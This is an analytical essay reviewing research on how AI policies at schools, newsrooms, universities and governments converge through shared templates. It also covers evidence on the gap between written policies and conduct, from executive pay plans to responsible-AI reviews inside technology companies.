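The most thorough comparison of AI guidance so far is *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,539 pages of guidance that 35 US states and Puerto Rico had issued for their schools. The researchers recorded which topics each document covers, traced its sources and compared its text with TeachAI's.

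Wyoming's guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the template. Across the documents, Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 shared ten-word sequences and 88 shared sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

The 6,239 sequences overlap. One copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so the total is equivalent to only about 69 such passages. Some may be stock descriptions of federal laws, which every state has reason to repeat. On the other hand, a threshold of 0.98 catches only sentences that are almost identical, so neither count includes paraphrased text. Some states definitely copied text, and a few copied heavily, but these figures can't establish how much of the guidance as a whole is borrowed.

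The sources in the state documents suggest how the wording spread. TeachAI and the US Department of Education each appear in 28 of the 36 documents, and the main federal law on student privacy appears in 29. Code.org, which appears in 16, wrote TeachAI's toolkit with TeachAI and another non-profit, Digital Promise. Beyond these organisations and the federal laws, states relied on very different material. Two thirds of the sources are cited by only one state, and two states share, on average, about one in eight of the sources that either cites. Neighbouring states have no more sources in common than distant ones.

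States also cite one another, mostly a few that published early, such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. (Memon helped write Washington's guidance.) Of the 61 citations, 53 only refer the reader to the other state's work. The other eight acknowledge borrowing, as when Wisconsin describes material as "borrowed from" Washington. The count leaves out unacknowledged borrowing, which the comparison of texts can help detect.

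Memon and colleagues found little sign that local conditions affect what state documents cover, as they should if states were adapting a common text to their own schools. Data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appear in 35 of the 36 documents, but rural or underserved districts appear in only 15, and states with large rural populations were no more likely to discuss them. The one clear exception was that states with many Native students were much more likely to discuss tribal communities. With 36 documents, the tests could detect only large differences, and a state may have good reasons for leaving such matters to its districts.

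Some states pass templates on to their schools. Ohio publishes a model policy, and Alabama's guidance includes text for school districts that begins "The (replace with the name of LEA) is committed to maintaining a risk register". LEA stands for local education agency, the official term for a district. A district can make this commitment in a few seconds by filling in its name, but keeping a register of every AI system that breaks the rules, with the names of the people responsible for each, would take someone a good part of the year.

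### Alike in outline

In other fields researchers have mostly compared what policies cover, and how similar the policies seem depends on how closely they are compared. Becker, Simon and Crum (2025), in the journal version of *Policies in Parallel?*, analysed AI guidelines from 52 news organisations in twelve countries, nearly all in Western Europe and North America. Of the 52, 47 call for openness about the use of AI, but 39 of those 47 do not specify how to tell readers. Human supervision is mentioned in 44, and 34 require it at all times for text and other products. A later research review, CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, found the same priorities.

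Becker and colleagues concluded that the guidelines were homogeneous on almost two thirds of the features they coded, and called the overall similarity "striking". Their test was lenient, because they counted a feature as homogeneous if more than 60% of the guidelines agreed on it, and on a yes-or-no question at least 50% always will. They also counted shared omissions. For example, 48 of the 52 guidelines have no mechanism for checking or enforcing compliance. That matters for whether newsrooms follow them, but it is poor evidence of copying, because newsrooms can omit the same thing independently.

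A comparison with the recent past gives better evidence of convergence. Earlier researchers who studied newsrooms' social media guidelines found no such homogeneity, although social media was also a new technology that worked in much the same way everywhere. One possible reason is that editors now have well-known models to follow. The Journalist's Resource quotes Becker and colleagues' view that early guidelines, such as those of the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, became "influential benchmarks for others" through trade publications and conferences.

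An earlier preprint by the same researchers, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), also compared the wording. They removed common words such as "the" and "on", listed the five-word sequences in each guideline and measured the cosine distance between the lists (one minus the cosine similarity). Cosine distance can also be calculated from embeddings, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which kind of likeness a study measured. The researchers did the same for ten general editorial guidelines as a benchmark. The AI guidelines were less alike than the general ones. Their most common distance was above 0.6, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for the benchmark.

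That result does not fit well with the idea that uncertainty about AI made newsrooms copy one another's text, though general guidelines have had decades to become similar. The result is also shaky because the researchers translated 31 of the 52 guidelines into English by machine, which can both create and destroy matches, and the guidelines clustered partly by original language. The distances also look too small. For two texts of equal length with no repeated five-word sequences, a distance of 0.5 means that half of these sequences in one also appear in the other, which would be close to plagiarism. The journal version does not include the comparison in its methods or findings.

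In *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025) read the policies of ten European news outlets and ten universities and stressed how much they varied within each sector. This need not contradict Becker and colleagues, because two newsrooms can agree that a human must check AI output and disagree about whether AI may illustrate an article. Both teams relied mostly on published policies, although Becker and colleagues got 19 of their 52 guidelines from the organisations or from other sources. Kaffee and colleagues checked 27 universities and discarded 17 that had no public guidelines. Policies written for outside readers may be more conventional than internal memos, in which case published collections exaggerate how similar policies are.

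In *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, LaFrance (2026) examined about 400 policies, guidance pages and other materials from the 50 flagship public universities in the United States, one in each state. At all 50, individual instructors decide whether students may use AI in a course, and 44 universities provide sample syllabus statements. Control over data and software is centralized, and 46 universities provide lists of approved tools or similar guidance. LaFrance considers this pattern consistent with institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organizations in the same field to become alike.

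The universities could also have reached the same arrangement without looking at one another. Professors already set the rules for their own courses, and central offices already answered for privacy law and contracts, so AI policies that follow this division of labour will look alike. LaFrance partly acknowledges this in arguing that AI has reinforced existing lines of authority. Because LaFrance coded themes and did not measure shared wording, the results cannot show whether the universities copied one another or started from the same structure. Their policies do differ within that structure, with 17 universities mentioning AI in their academic integrity codes and the other 33 relying on older rules against unauthorised help.

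In *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, Manikonda and Outlaw (2026) gathered AI policies from 130 US universities and found only eight business schools among them with their own policy. They used sentence embeddings to compare each school's policy with its university's. The average cosine similarity was 0.77, with a range from 0.59 to 0.99, and they concluded that most of the schools differed from their universities. But a score of 0.77 could also mean that the policies were rather alike. It is hard to interpret without knowing how a business school's policy scores against another university's, and Manikonda and Outlaw give no figures for similarity between universities. Their comparison of the content is more informative. University policies concentrate on data security and risk, while the schools' policies pay more attention to teaching and to particular tools.

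Copying should be easiest to spot in forms, because they contain little prose that could hide it. Many governments publish registers of the AI systems they use. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 entries covering 72 countries and matched each register's questions to a common list of 23 fields. Every register includes the system's name and the responsible organisation, and most include a description. Only the US register includes how people can appeal. The average overlap between two registers was 0.53 by the Jaccard measure, with a range of 0.21 to 0.85.

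Das and Guha found no clear regional groups among the registers. Chile's and Colombia's were the most alike, which could suggest that Latin American governments copy one another, but Mexico's was almost as similar to a European one. Registers adopted within two years of each other were barely more alike than the rest (0.54 against 0.50), and chance could easily explain the difference.

Even with a shared form, registers can give the public very different amounts of information. The US register has 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies filled in each field for only 55% of entries. Argentina's register has five fields, all filled in for every entry.

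### The same cases, different answers

Students and employees usually want to know whether a policy lets them do something, not whether it resembles another institution's. To test whether policies answer that question, Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, wrote 15 short cases of a student using AI and applied the public policies of 20 Australian universities to each. The cases varied in what the AI did, from suggesting an outline to writing most of a draft, and in whether the student admitted using it. Each of the 300 combinations received one of five answers: clearly permitted, permitted with conditions, potential breach, clearly prohibited, or indeterminate, meaning that the documents did not support an answer.

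Twenty universities differed on whether a student could keep one AI-written paragraph and disclose it. Five permitted this with conditions, five clearly prohibited it, eight treated it as a potential breach, and two gave no answer. The split was the same for a student who had AI reword their own text and disclosed it. Sixteen gave no answer for a student who used AI to find sources and then checked them. All 20 agreed only when the assignment itself banned AI.

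A comparison of wording could easily miss the difference between Curtin University's and RMIT University's guidance on AI. Neither university's binding rules mentioned AI, so students had to rely on the guidance. Under Curtin's, students need written permission by default. RMIT's refers students to their course requirements and has no rule for courses without any. Poudyal could not classify one of 15 cases at Curtin, compared with ten of 15 at RMIT. If another university copied Curtin's pages but dropped the sentence about permission, almost any similarity score would stay high, but the guidance would no longer answer most of its students' questions.

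The individual classifications are uncertain. Poudyal did the main coding with the help of an AI agent, and a second person, working without AI on a sample of 75 combinations, chose the same answer for only 57% of them. Some of the variation between universities may therefore be variation between readers. That would still be a problem for students, who also have to interpret the policies alone and have less time to do it. The study shows that a shared list of topics does little to guarantee the same answers, but it does not show that near-identical texts give opposite answers, because nobody measured how alike the Australian policies are in wording.

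The finding also affects how to interpret LaFrance's results. If every flagship university lets instructors decide, their policies have converged, but a student at any one of them may still face opposite rules in different courses.

### When likeness means copying, and when it helps

Two policies can be similar because they have a common cause, even if their writers had no contact. American schools must all follow the same privacy laws, and there are a limited number of ways to tell teachers not to upload student records. Two states with matching policies may also have both copied a third party. Das and Guha make the same point about registers, arguing that governments with similar administrative problems and a limited vocabulary for AI will produce similar forms, so similarity alone cannot establish borrowing.

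An acknowledgement settles whether a text was copied, and drafts or emails might too. Long identical passages are also strong evidence, especially if they contain something nobody would write twice by accident. A shared mistake is stronger still. Kingsland's ordinance refers to a kind of industrial zone that the city doesn't have, and a mismatch like that suggests the text came from elsewhere, even if the wording has changed. Dates help establish who could have copied whom, but many institutions make this difficult. Only 28% of the state guidance documents include a version history.

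Proof that an institution copied its rules doesn't show that copying was a bad idea. Shared wording saves effort for institutions that could not have written anything as good, and it helps people who deal with several institutions. A company that sells software to 30 cities can prepare one set of answers, and a city clerk can compare the answers. Shared rules also make it easier to notice when an institution has quietly left one out.

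Uniform wording does the most harm where the right answer depends on local facts. A template's writers cannot know who approves new tools locally or whether a rural district has the staff to evaluate them. Institutions that copy a template also inherit its oversights. Only eight of the 36 state documents discuss AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, and most of those eight were published or updated in 2026. Officials in states that adopted model text before then have to notice the omission themselves.

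Americans often describe their states as laboratories that try different policies and learn from the results. If most states start from one toolkit, the country as a whole also runs fewer experiments and has less to learn from, even if every state reports honestly on how its guidance worked.

Das and Guha propose a compromise for registers in which every government defines a small core in the same way, such as the responsible organisation and the date of the last update, and can add modules for matters like risk, procurement and appeals. Institutions could do something similar with policies by sharing definitions and the disclosure rule word for word. Each would write its own provisions for naming people, setting limits and setting defaults for when nobody has decided. Many templates already leave blanks for names, but limits and defaults are harder to leave blank because the document would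 look unfinished.

### Whether AI adds to the sameness

None of the copying described so far requires AI. AI drafting would make policies more alike only if it replaced drafts that people would have written themselves or smoothed out changes they would have made to a template.

Two city managers who use chatbots from rival companies might get much the same policy without either having seen the other's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer and studied how different models responded. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different developers also gave strikingly similar answers. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it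 as a weaver.

A request for a metaphor gives a model almost no detail to work from, whereas a request for a policy can include the organisation's size, its software and its past mistakes, if the user supplies them. Spell often supplied little more than a subject and the name of his city. The models in the experiment are also more than a year old, and newer ones may give either more varied or less varied answers.

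In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) compared argumentative essays that people wrote with and without AI help. Essays by different people became more alike when they wrote with a model tuned on human feedback, as commercial chatbots are, but not when they wrote with an untuned model. The added similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. The effect on policies should therefore depend heavily on how much of the text the official writes, and an official who types only "yes" adds no variety.

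AI could make policies more or less similar to one another. Law and habit already make them more alike than essays, so AI has less variety to remove, and drafters may use it to add local detail. But it might also produce policies that are worded differently in every sentence and still make all the same choices. Word-for-word overlap would then fall while similarity of meaning stayed high, and a researcher who measured only overlap would report that policies were becoming more diverse.

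An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would describe 20 varied organisations and ask people to write an AI policy for each. Some people would write unaided, some with a template, some with a chatbot given only the organisation's name, and some with a chatbot given the full description. The researchers would compare the texts by both measures and, as Poudyal did, apply each policy to a fixed set of cases. The cases matter most because they would show whether the policies lead to different decisions where the organisations differ.

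Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on policy texts, and researchers comparing real policies did not separate AI-drafted documents from the rest. Memon and colleagues came nearest, noting that 11 of the 36 state documents disclose some use of AI in their preparation. They plan to release the documents, so anyone could check whether those 11 are more alike than the other 25. The result would be only a rough guide, because a state may have used AI just to tidy the grammar, and some of the 25 may have been prepared with AI without disclosing it.

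## What earlier research found when it compared policies with conduct

To learn whether institutions follow the rules they have written or copied, researchers need records of what people did. Such records are scarce, and much of the early evidence for decoupling, the gap between policy and conduct, came from close study of single organisations. These studies can establish that the gap exists but not how common it is. The best large tests, none of which concerns AI, come from fields where the law or the market produces records of share grants, factory inspections or who holds which job each year.

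### Pay plans and buybacks that stayed on paper

In the 1970s, large US companies began adopting long-term incentive plans, which reward executives with shares or cash if the company meets set goals over several years. Shareholders liked the plans, but executives had less reason to because the plans put their pay at risk. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a plan and then made little or no use of it. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later adopters more often seemed to want the legitimacy of having one.

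Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied how share prices responded to the announcement of 197 plans, 102 of which companies adopted but did not implement. Over two days around the mailing of the announcement, shares beat their expected return by an average of 1.85% for plans that companies went on to use and 2.13% for plans that they did not. The wording of the announcement mattered more than whether the company used the plan. Some companies explained that the plan would align executives' interests with those of shareholders, and others gave a different reason or none.

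| Two-day gain in share price | Plan used | Plan not used |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement cites shareholders' interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Announcement does not | 1.44% | 1.37% |

The gains had not faded a year later. Investors could also have found out which plans were empty. Companies announced the plans in proxy statements, the documents they send to shareholders before the annual meeting, and Westphal and Zajac used later proxy statements to check whether the companies had granted any shares.

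Unused plans also seem to have helped executives avoid board reform. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board that supervised him. In a model of which companies made that change, those with an unused plan in the previous three years had about 0.44 times the odds of separating the two jobs as companies without a plan (a log-odds coefficient of −0.825). Plans that companies did use were associated with even lower odds, so shareholders may have accepted a pay plan in place of board reform without checking whether the plan was used. The model controls for how strong the board already was, but not for everything that might make an executive both inclined to favor unused plans and hard to dislodge.

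Share buybacks offer a finer measure, because the number of shares a company buys can be compared with the number it announced it might buy. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 companies that adopted 544 buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 programmes in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with an open programme bought 9% of the shares still available under it. Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, and when their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had not followed through on buybacks or pay plans. Directors apparently learned on one board that a company could announce a programme without completing it, and brought that knowledge to other boards.

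Westphal and Zajac call decoupling common and predictable, but their evidence supports "common" better than "predictable". Where the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, yearly share purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with the average of 9 percent. The difference associated with board ties was larger. Purchases were two points lower at companies whose board-tied partners had bought none of their promised shares than at those whose partners had bought all of them. These patterns are real across hundreds of companies, but nobody could use them to tell whether a particular programme was being carried out.

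An unfinished buyback is also not necessarily a broken promise, because the programmes set no deadline and a company may need the cash or decide that its shares have become expensive. David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, accepted that some companies announce programmes they never plan to pursue, but said in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) that these are rare and that most programmes have sound economic motives. His view conflicts less with Westphal and Zajac's than it seems to, since they counted shares and he was talking about intentions. The pay plans are clearer evidence of broken promises, because 54% of them led to no grants at all and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many.

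Investors can also change what they reward. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes later work by the same two researchers, who found that buyback announcements lowered share prices until the mid-1980s and raised them afterwards, as beliefs about good corporate practice shifted. Likewise, a company gets credit for having an AI policy for as long as customers and regulators believe that responsible companies have one.

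### The ethics officer's other job

Ethics policies seldom promise anything an outsider can count. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran instead counted the people and activities behind the policies, in a survey they ran in 1994 and 1995 (*Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, reprinted 2013). They wrote to 990 of the largest US companies, and 254 replied.

Of those companies, 98% addressed ethics in a formal document. Just over half had put a single officer in charge of ethics, as federal sentencing guidelines recommended, but 54% of those officers spent no more than a tenth of their time on it. Nearly a third of chief executives went a year without attending a meeting that was mainly about ethics. Half the companies ran a telephone line for questions and complaints, and a quarter of those lines received at most one call a month for every 10,000 employees. About half the companies never asked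 an outsider to help evaluate their ethics programme.

"When you look at what they're doing, there's not much follow-up," Weaver said in Newswise's *How serious is big business about ethics*. The companies that ignored the questionnaire may well have had less to report, which would mean follow-up was even weaker than the survey suggests. But the survey measured support for the policies, not behaviour, and Weaver and colleagues warn against assuming that a company with little formal ethics activity is unethical. A tenth of one officer's time might be enough in a company whose managers already behave well, while a full department might not help where bonuses reward misconduct.

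Some evidence links the character of an ethics programme to what employees report. *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* found that employees of a large financial services company who saw its programme as affirming ethical values also reported better results on seven outcomes. But contented employees may rate the programme and everything else favourably, so a survey of one company can't establish whether the contentment or the view of the programme came first.

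### Does reading the code help?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment to test whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, changes decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short cases about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer. They told some participants to consider the code when deciding and used the others as a control group. They observed no effect on the decisions.

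With 168 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison on one case would reliably detect only a moderate difference, of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. The participants also faced no deadline or manager, and nobody would check their answers. The right choice may be obvious in that setting without a code. The experiment tested only whether reading a code changes a person's judgment, but a real code might matter more as something to point to when a manager asks for the wrong thing.

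Larger studies of related questions had similar results. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) reported that people cheated less on a paid puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments than after trying to recall ten books. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment, with 4,674 people in 19 laboratories in their main analysis. Those with a chance to cheat claimed 0.11 more solved puzzles after recalling the commandments, which was the opposite of the original effect but too small to distinguish from zero. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled three decades of research on unethical choices at work. After they accounted for other influences, the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code.

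Emailing a new AI policy to all staff and collecting their electronic signatures will probably change what they do very little on its own.

### Certified, and no cleaner

ISO 14001 is the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It requires an organisation to write an environmental policy with objectives, assign responsibilities, train staff, monitor progress and correct what goes wrong, but it does not limit pollution. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), more than 320,000 organisations have had their systems certified against it since 1996.

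In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified industrial organisations through interviews. Much of what he found was ceremonial, with paperwork that satisfied the auditors but had little connection to daily work. Some of the organisations did improve their practices, but nine cases are too few to show which outcome is typical.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, and grouped the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard. Overall, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than the uncertified ones.

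A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which plants implement the standard well, and so can expect only the average result. Suppose that good implementation cuts a plant's pollution by 12%, that poor implementation does nothing, and that a third of certified plants implement the standard well. Certified plants would then cut pollution by an average of 4%, which would be hard to detect in a study of ordinary size. The standard would work when implemented well, but the certificate would be almost no help in predicting a plant's pollution. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* likewise attributes the standard's disappointing record to firms that keep it separate from their business practices. Researchers have since turned to why firms implement it substantively or only symbolically.

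### Which diversity measures changed the workforce

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used a better measure of results than most studies. Larger private employers in the US must report each year how many women and men of each race hold each type of job. The researchers matched those reports for 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of which diversity practices each had introduced and when. They could then compare each workplace before and after it introduced a practice.

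Measures meant to reduce managers' bias, such as diversity training and grading managers on diversity, did least to increase the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer made someone responsible for diversity, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or dedicated staff. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%. The odds rose by 27% for black women and 12% for black men.

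Those figures are changes in odds, and they sound larger than they are. If black women held 2% of management jobs, a 27% rise in the odds would take them to about 2.5%. That is still a real change in who holds management jobs, and more than most of the other measures achieved.

Training, mentoring and other measures also worked better in workplaces that had assigned responsibility. The same training course could therefore be useful in one company and a formality in another, depending on whether anyone was responsible for checking its results. However, employers chose their own measures, and those that set up a committee may already have been keener to change. Comparing each workplace with its own past removes lasting differences between employers, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a new commitment to change led an employer both to set up the committee and to make the promotions.

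### How courts came to accept the paperwork

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that courts had learned from employers what compliance looks like, so an employer might avoid trouble in court even if its measures achieved nothing.

Edelman's account starts with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate but does not say what they must do to avoid it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, and told employers that these would protect them. As these structures spread, people came to see them as marks of a fair employer. She describes judges first merely mentioning the structures, then treating them as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, and finally deferring to them, inferring fair treatment from their presence without examining whether they work. She called this legal endogeneity,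 meaning that the organisations under a law help to determine its content.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined judges' deference to employers' formal structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required judges to rule on features of the organisation.

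The Supreme Court gave the structures more weight in 1998. It ruled in two cases that an employer could, in some circumstances, defend itself against a claim of harassment by a supervisor. The employer had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. In one of the cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, the city had a policy against harassment but lost because it had never given the policy to the lifeguards who worked on its beaches. Judges can therefore look beyond a written policy to what the employer did, at least when the failure is that plain. The case would have been harder if every lifeguard had signed the policy but no supervisor had taken it seriously.

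AI law leaves plenty of room for the same process because phrases such as "appropriate" oversight or "reasonable" care are open to interpretation, and the people now interpreting them are mostly writing templates, standards and compliance guides. The AI Act's presumption in favour of companies that follow a harmonised standard is also a form of deference. It is less worrying than the deference Edelman described in one respect, because public bodies commission the standard and can reject it. In the US, much will depend on what a court considers reasonable, and the first judges to hear these cases may look at what other companies do and find that they all have the same policy.

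### When organisations kept their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined the circumstances in which facilities that promise to police themselves then improve their compliance. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made this promise to the Environmental Protection Agency.

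Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, even though they are the ones a regulator would most like to reform this way.

Frequent inspection and a specific threat create different incentives, which is why the first two findings seem to conflict. A plant that expects an inspection every year has a continuing reason to run its programme properly, and knows that its competitors bear the same cost. A plant that signs a pledge to end the threat of prosecution gets what it wanted as soon as it signs. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on an organisation's willingness to behave well but can't replace enforcement.

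### Paper rules that came to life

A rule adopted for show sometimes changes practice later, and two detailed studies describe how. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure while its managers kept allocating money at their own discretion. The agency hired people to produce convincing paperwork, and these newcomers believed in the procedure. As their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to allocate money the way its documents described.

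For *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an urban US elementary school. Teachers there had long run their classrooms as they saw fit, whatever the official accountability policy required, until a new principal began to enforce it. Teachers lost their sense of what was expected of them and what their work meant, and fought back. Enforcement brought practice into line with the policy but left the staff in turmoil. The teachers' old routines had presumably done some good that the policy didn't mention, and anyone enforcing a long-dormant AI policy might lose similar benefits.

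Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that when a company describes itself as more responsible than it is, the description can raise expectations and give employees and critics something to hold it to. If companies could announce only what they had already achieved, many would announce nothing and aim for nothing. Their argument is theoretical, and the findings on unused pay plans count against it, because investors rewarded the announcement and then seem to have stopped pressing. Talk puts pressure on a company only if somebody remembers it and can later embarrass the company with it. That is difficult with a vague aspiration such as "we put people first", because it is never clear that the company has failed to meet it.

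### How far the conditions carry over to AI

There is good evidence that surveillance helps written policies change practice, provided that the watchers look at conduct. Westphal and Zajac found no sign that the presence of large investors made companies complete their buyback programmes, even though these investors had money at stake and every right to ask questions. In the simplest model, companies with more institutional owners bought back fewer shares, but that result disappeared in the fullest model. Air inspectors, who visit plants, had the opposite effect. Surveillance is currently the condition that AI governance meets least well. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, and inspectors would have no agreed measure of fairness to check. Nobody keeps an annual count of AI systems' wrong decisions comparable to the counts of workers by race and sex that governments have kept since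 the 1960s.

Making a named person responsible is easier to carry over to AI governance, and it costs little. The diversity research is the best reason to expect it to help, but the ethics survey suggests that companies will dilute it by giving the title to someone who already has a full-time role. A template can state what the AI officer is responsible for but can't give the officer time to do it, so anyone assessing such a policy would learn more from the officer's calendar than from the policy's wording.

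Internal power probably matters more for AI than the small coefficients in the buyback study imply. In that study, executives stood to lose some freedom over spare cash. Executives stand to lose far more from an AI rule that could delay a product launch, and the executive it would restrain often decides whether it applies. *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), a further analysis of corporate ethics programmes, adds that outside pressure tends to produce programmes that are easy to detach from the work, whereas commitment from top management can produce either that kind or programmes that are integrated into it. Pressure on companies to have an AI policy is now intense and comes largely from outside. If AI policies follow the same pattern as the pay plans, organisations that adopt one today because everyone else has are more likely to leave it unused than those that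 wrote theirs early. No study has yet tested this for AI policies.

AI policies may also go out of date sooner. The agency set the same budgets and the school taught the same children each year, so a rule could still apply even if it took time to gain supporters. An AI policy written around one product may be obsolete before anyone starts to enforce it.

AI drafting could also keep organisations from changing in the way that the agency Tilcsik studied did. Its managers wanted only paperwork, but they had to hire people to write it, and those people took the rules seriously. An organisation that has a chatbot write its AI policy, fill in its risk register and draft the annual report on both does not need to hire anyone for that work.

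## What happens to responsible-AI policies inside companies

Large technology companies have tried something much like what Tilcsik's agency did. They promised fairness and accountability in published principles, then hired engineers, social scientists and product managers to apply them. Two teams of researchers asked these employees what happened when they applied the principles to products that were due to ship.

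### Agreeable colleagues and a launch date

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at companies with at least 6,000 employees. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

Most interviewees described engineers and product managers as happy to help until helping threatened the schedule. Sam (all names are pseudonyms), who had worked at one of the largest companies, recalled teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Ethics staff could not order a change, such as relabelling a faulty dataset, and product managers controlled the time and much of the money needed to make it. Product teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, often after training the model, when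 the remaining fixes were expensive. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while still designing the product.

Companies judged their teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and teams could rarely prove that ethics work improved those figures. One intern's team looked for evidence that harm linked to the platform would cost the company more than the engagement lost by preventing it, but he didn't think he saw any while he was there. When another interviewee recommended software for testing whether a model treats groups equally, even willing engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and neither the law nor the research provided an answer.

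Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the work. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff relied on personal contacts because they had no formal authority, so a reshuffle could undo months of persuasion. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This was a sensible tactic, but it avoided words that companies put in their published principles.

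Anyone who raised a concern took a personal risk. Promotions depended on launches and metrics, and no procedure protected a person who wanted to delay a launch. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, but he left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Ali and colleagues found that these pressures often fell hardest on staff from marginalised backgrounds, who were also among the most committed to the work.

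Most of this account comes from ethics staff, who have obvious reasons to see product managers as the obstacle. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside the field, who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

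### Reviews that measure more than they change

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At several of the companies, a responsible-AI review had become compulsory before release, alongside the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. It had started as an optional service, and one participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to use it. Product teams now had to submit risk assessments and test results, which senior leaders read closely enough to point out data that looked cherry-picked.

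People carried out these reviews and took them seriously, but the reviews often had little effect on the product. A scientist whose company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures was brought in before a major launch and told, "You have 3 months before we ship", and that the findings would not change that.

The staff could measure problems far more freely than they could fix them, because only the fixes interfered with other people's goals. One team built a fairness measure into the platform its company used to test product changes. "Getting it included is one thing," a participant said, "having people take action on it is another." Another ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team considered the ability to handle them a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter advice on other parts of the system. Product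 teams also liked quick patches. One company imposed a list of blocked terms before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that a product team could be persuaded to act by arguments that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, or that the company was in the middle of a public scandal. The legal argument worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could prevail however unhappy executives were. When there was no legal risk and fairness work would clearly harm the product's results, another saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". The study's title refers to the limited work that still gets done, by analogy with the "minimum viable product" that software companies release first.

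Relying on the law has drawbacks. Some teams moved staff from explaining systems to users to preparing for regulators, and one participant felt they were now doing right by the company but not by the people who would use its products. This reliance also makes ethics staff dependent on the timing of legislation. If the participants were right about what persuades product teams, the EU weakened the position of ethics staff when it postponed its high-risk rules.

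A review that changes little has not necessarily failed. Several participants did not want the final say. They saw their job as giving good analysis to product managers, who also had to consider cost and benefits to users. Judging the reviews would require knowing how many serious problems they found and how many of those the company fixed, but neither team of researchers could count them. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented, but that figure would include auditors who had only one recommendation ignored in their whole career.

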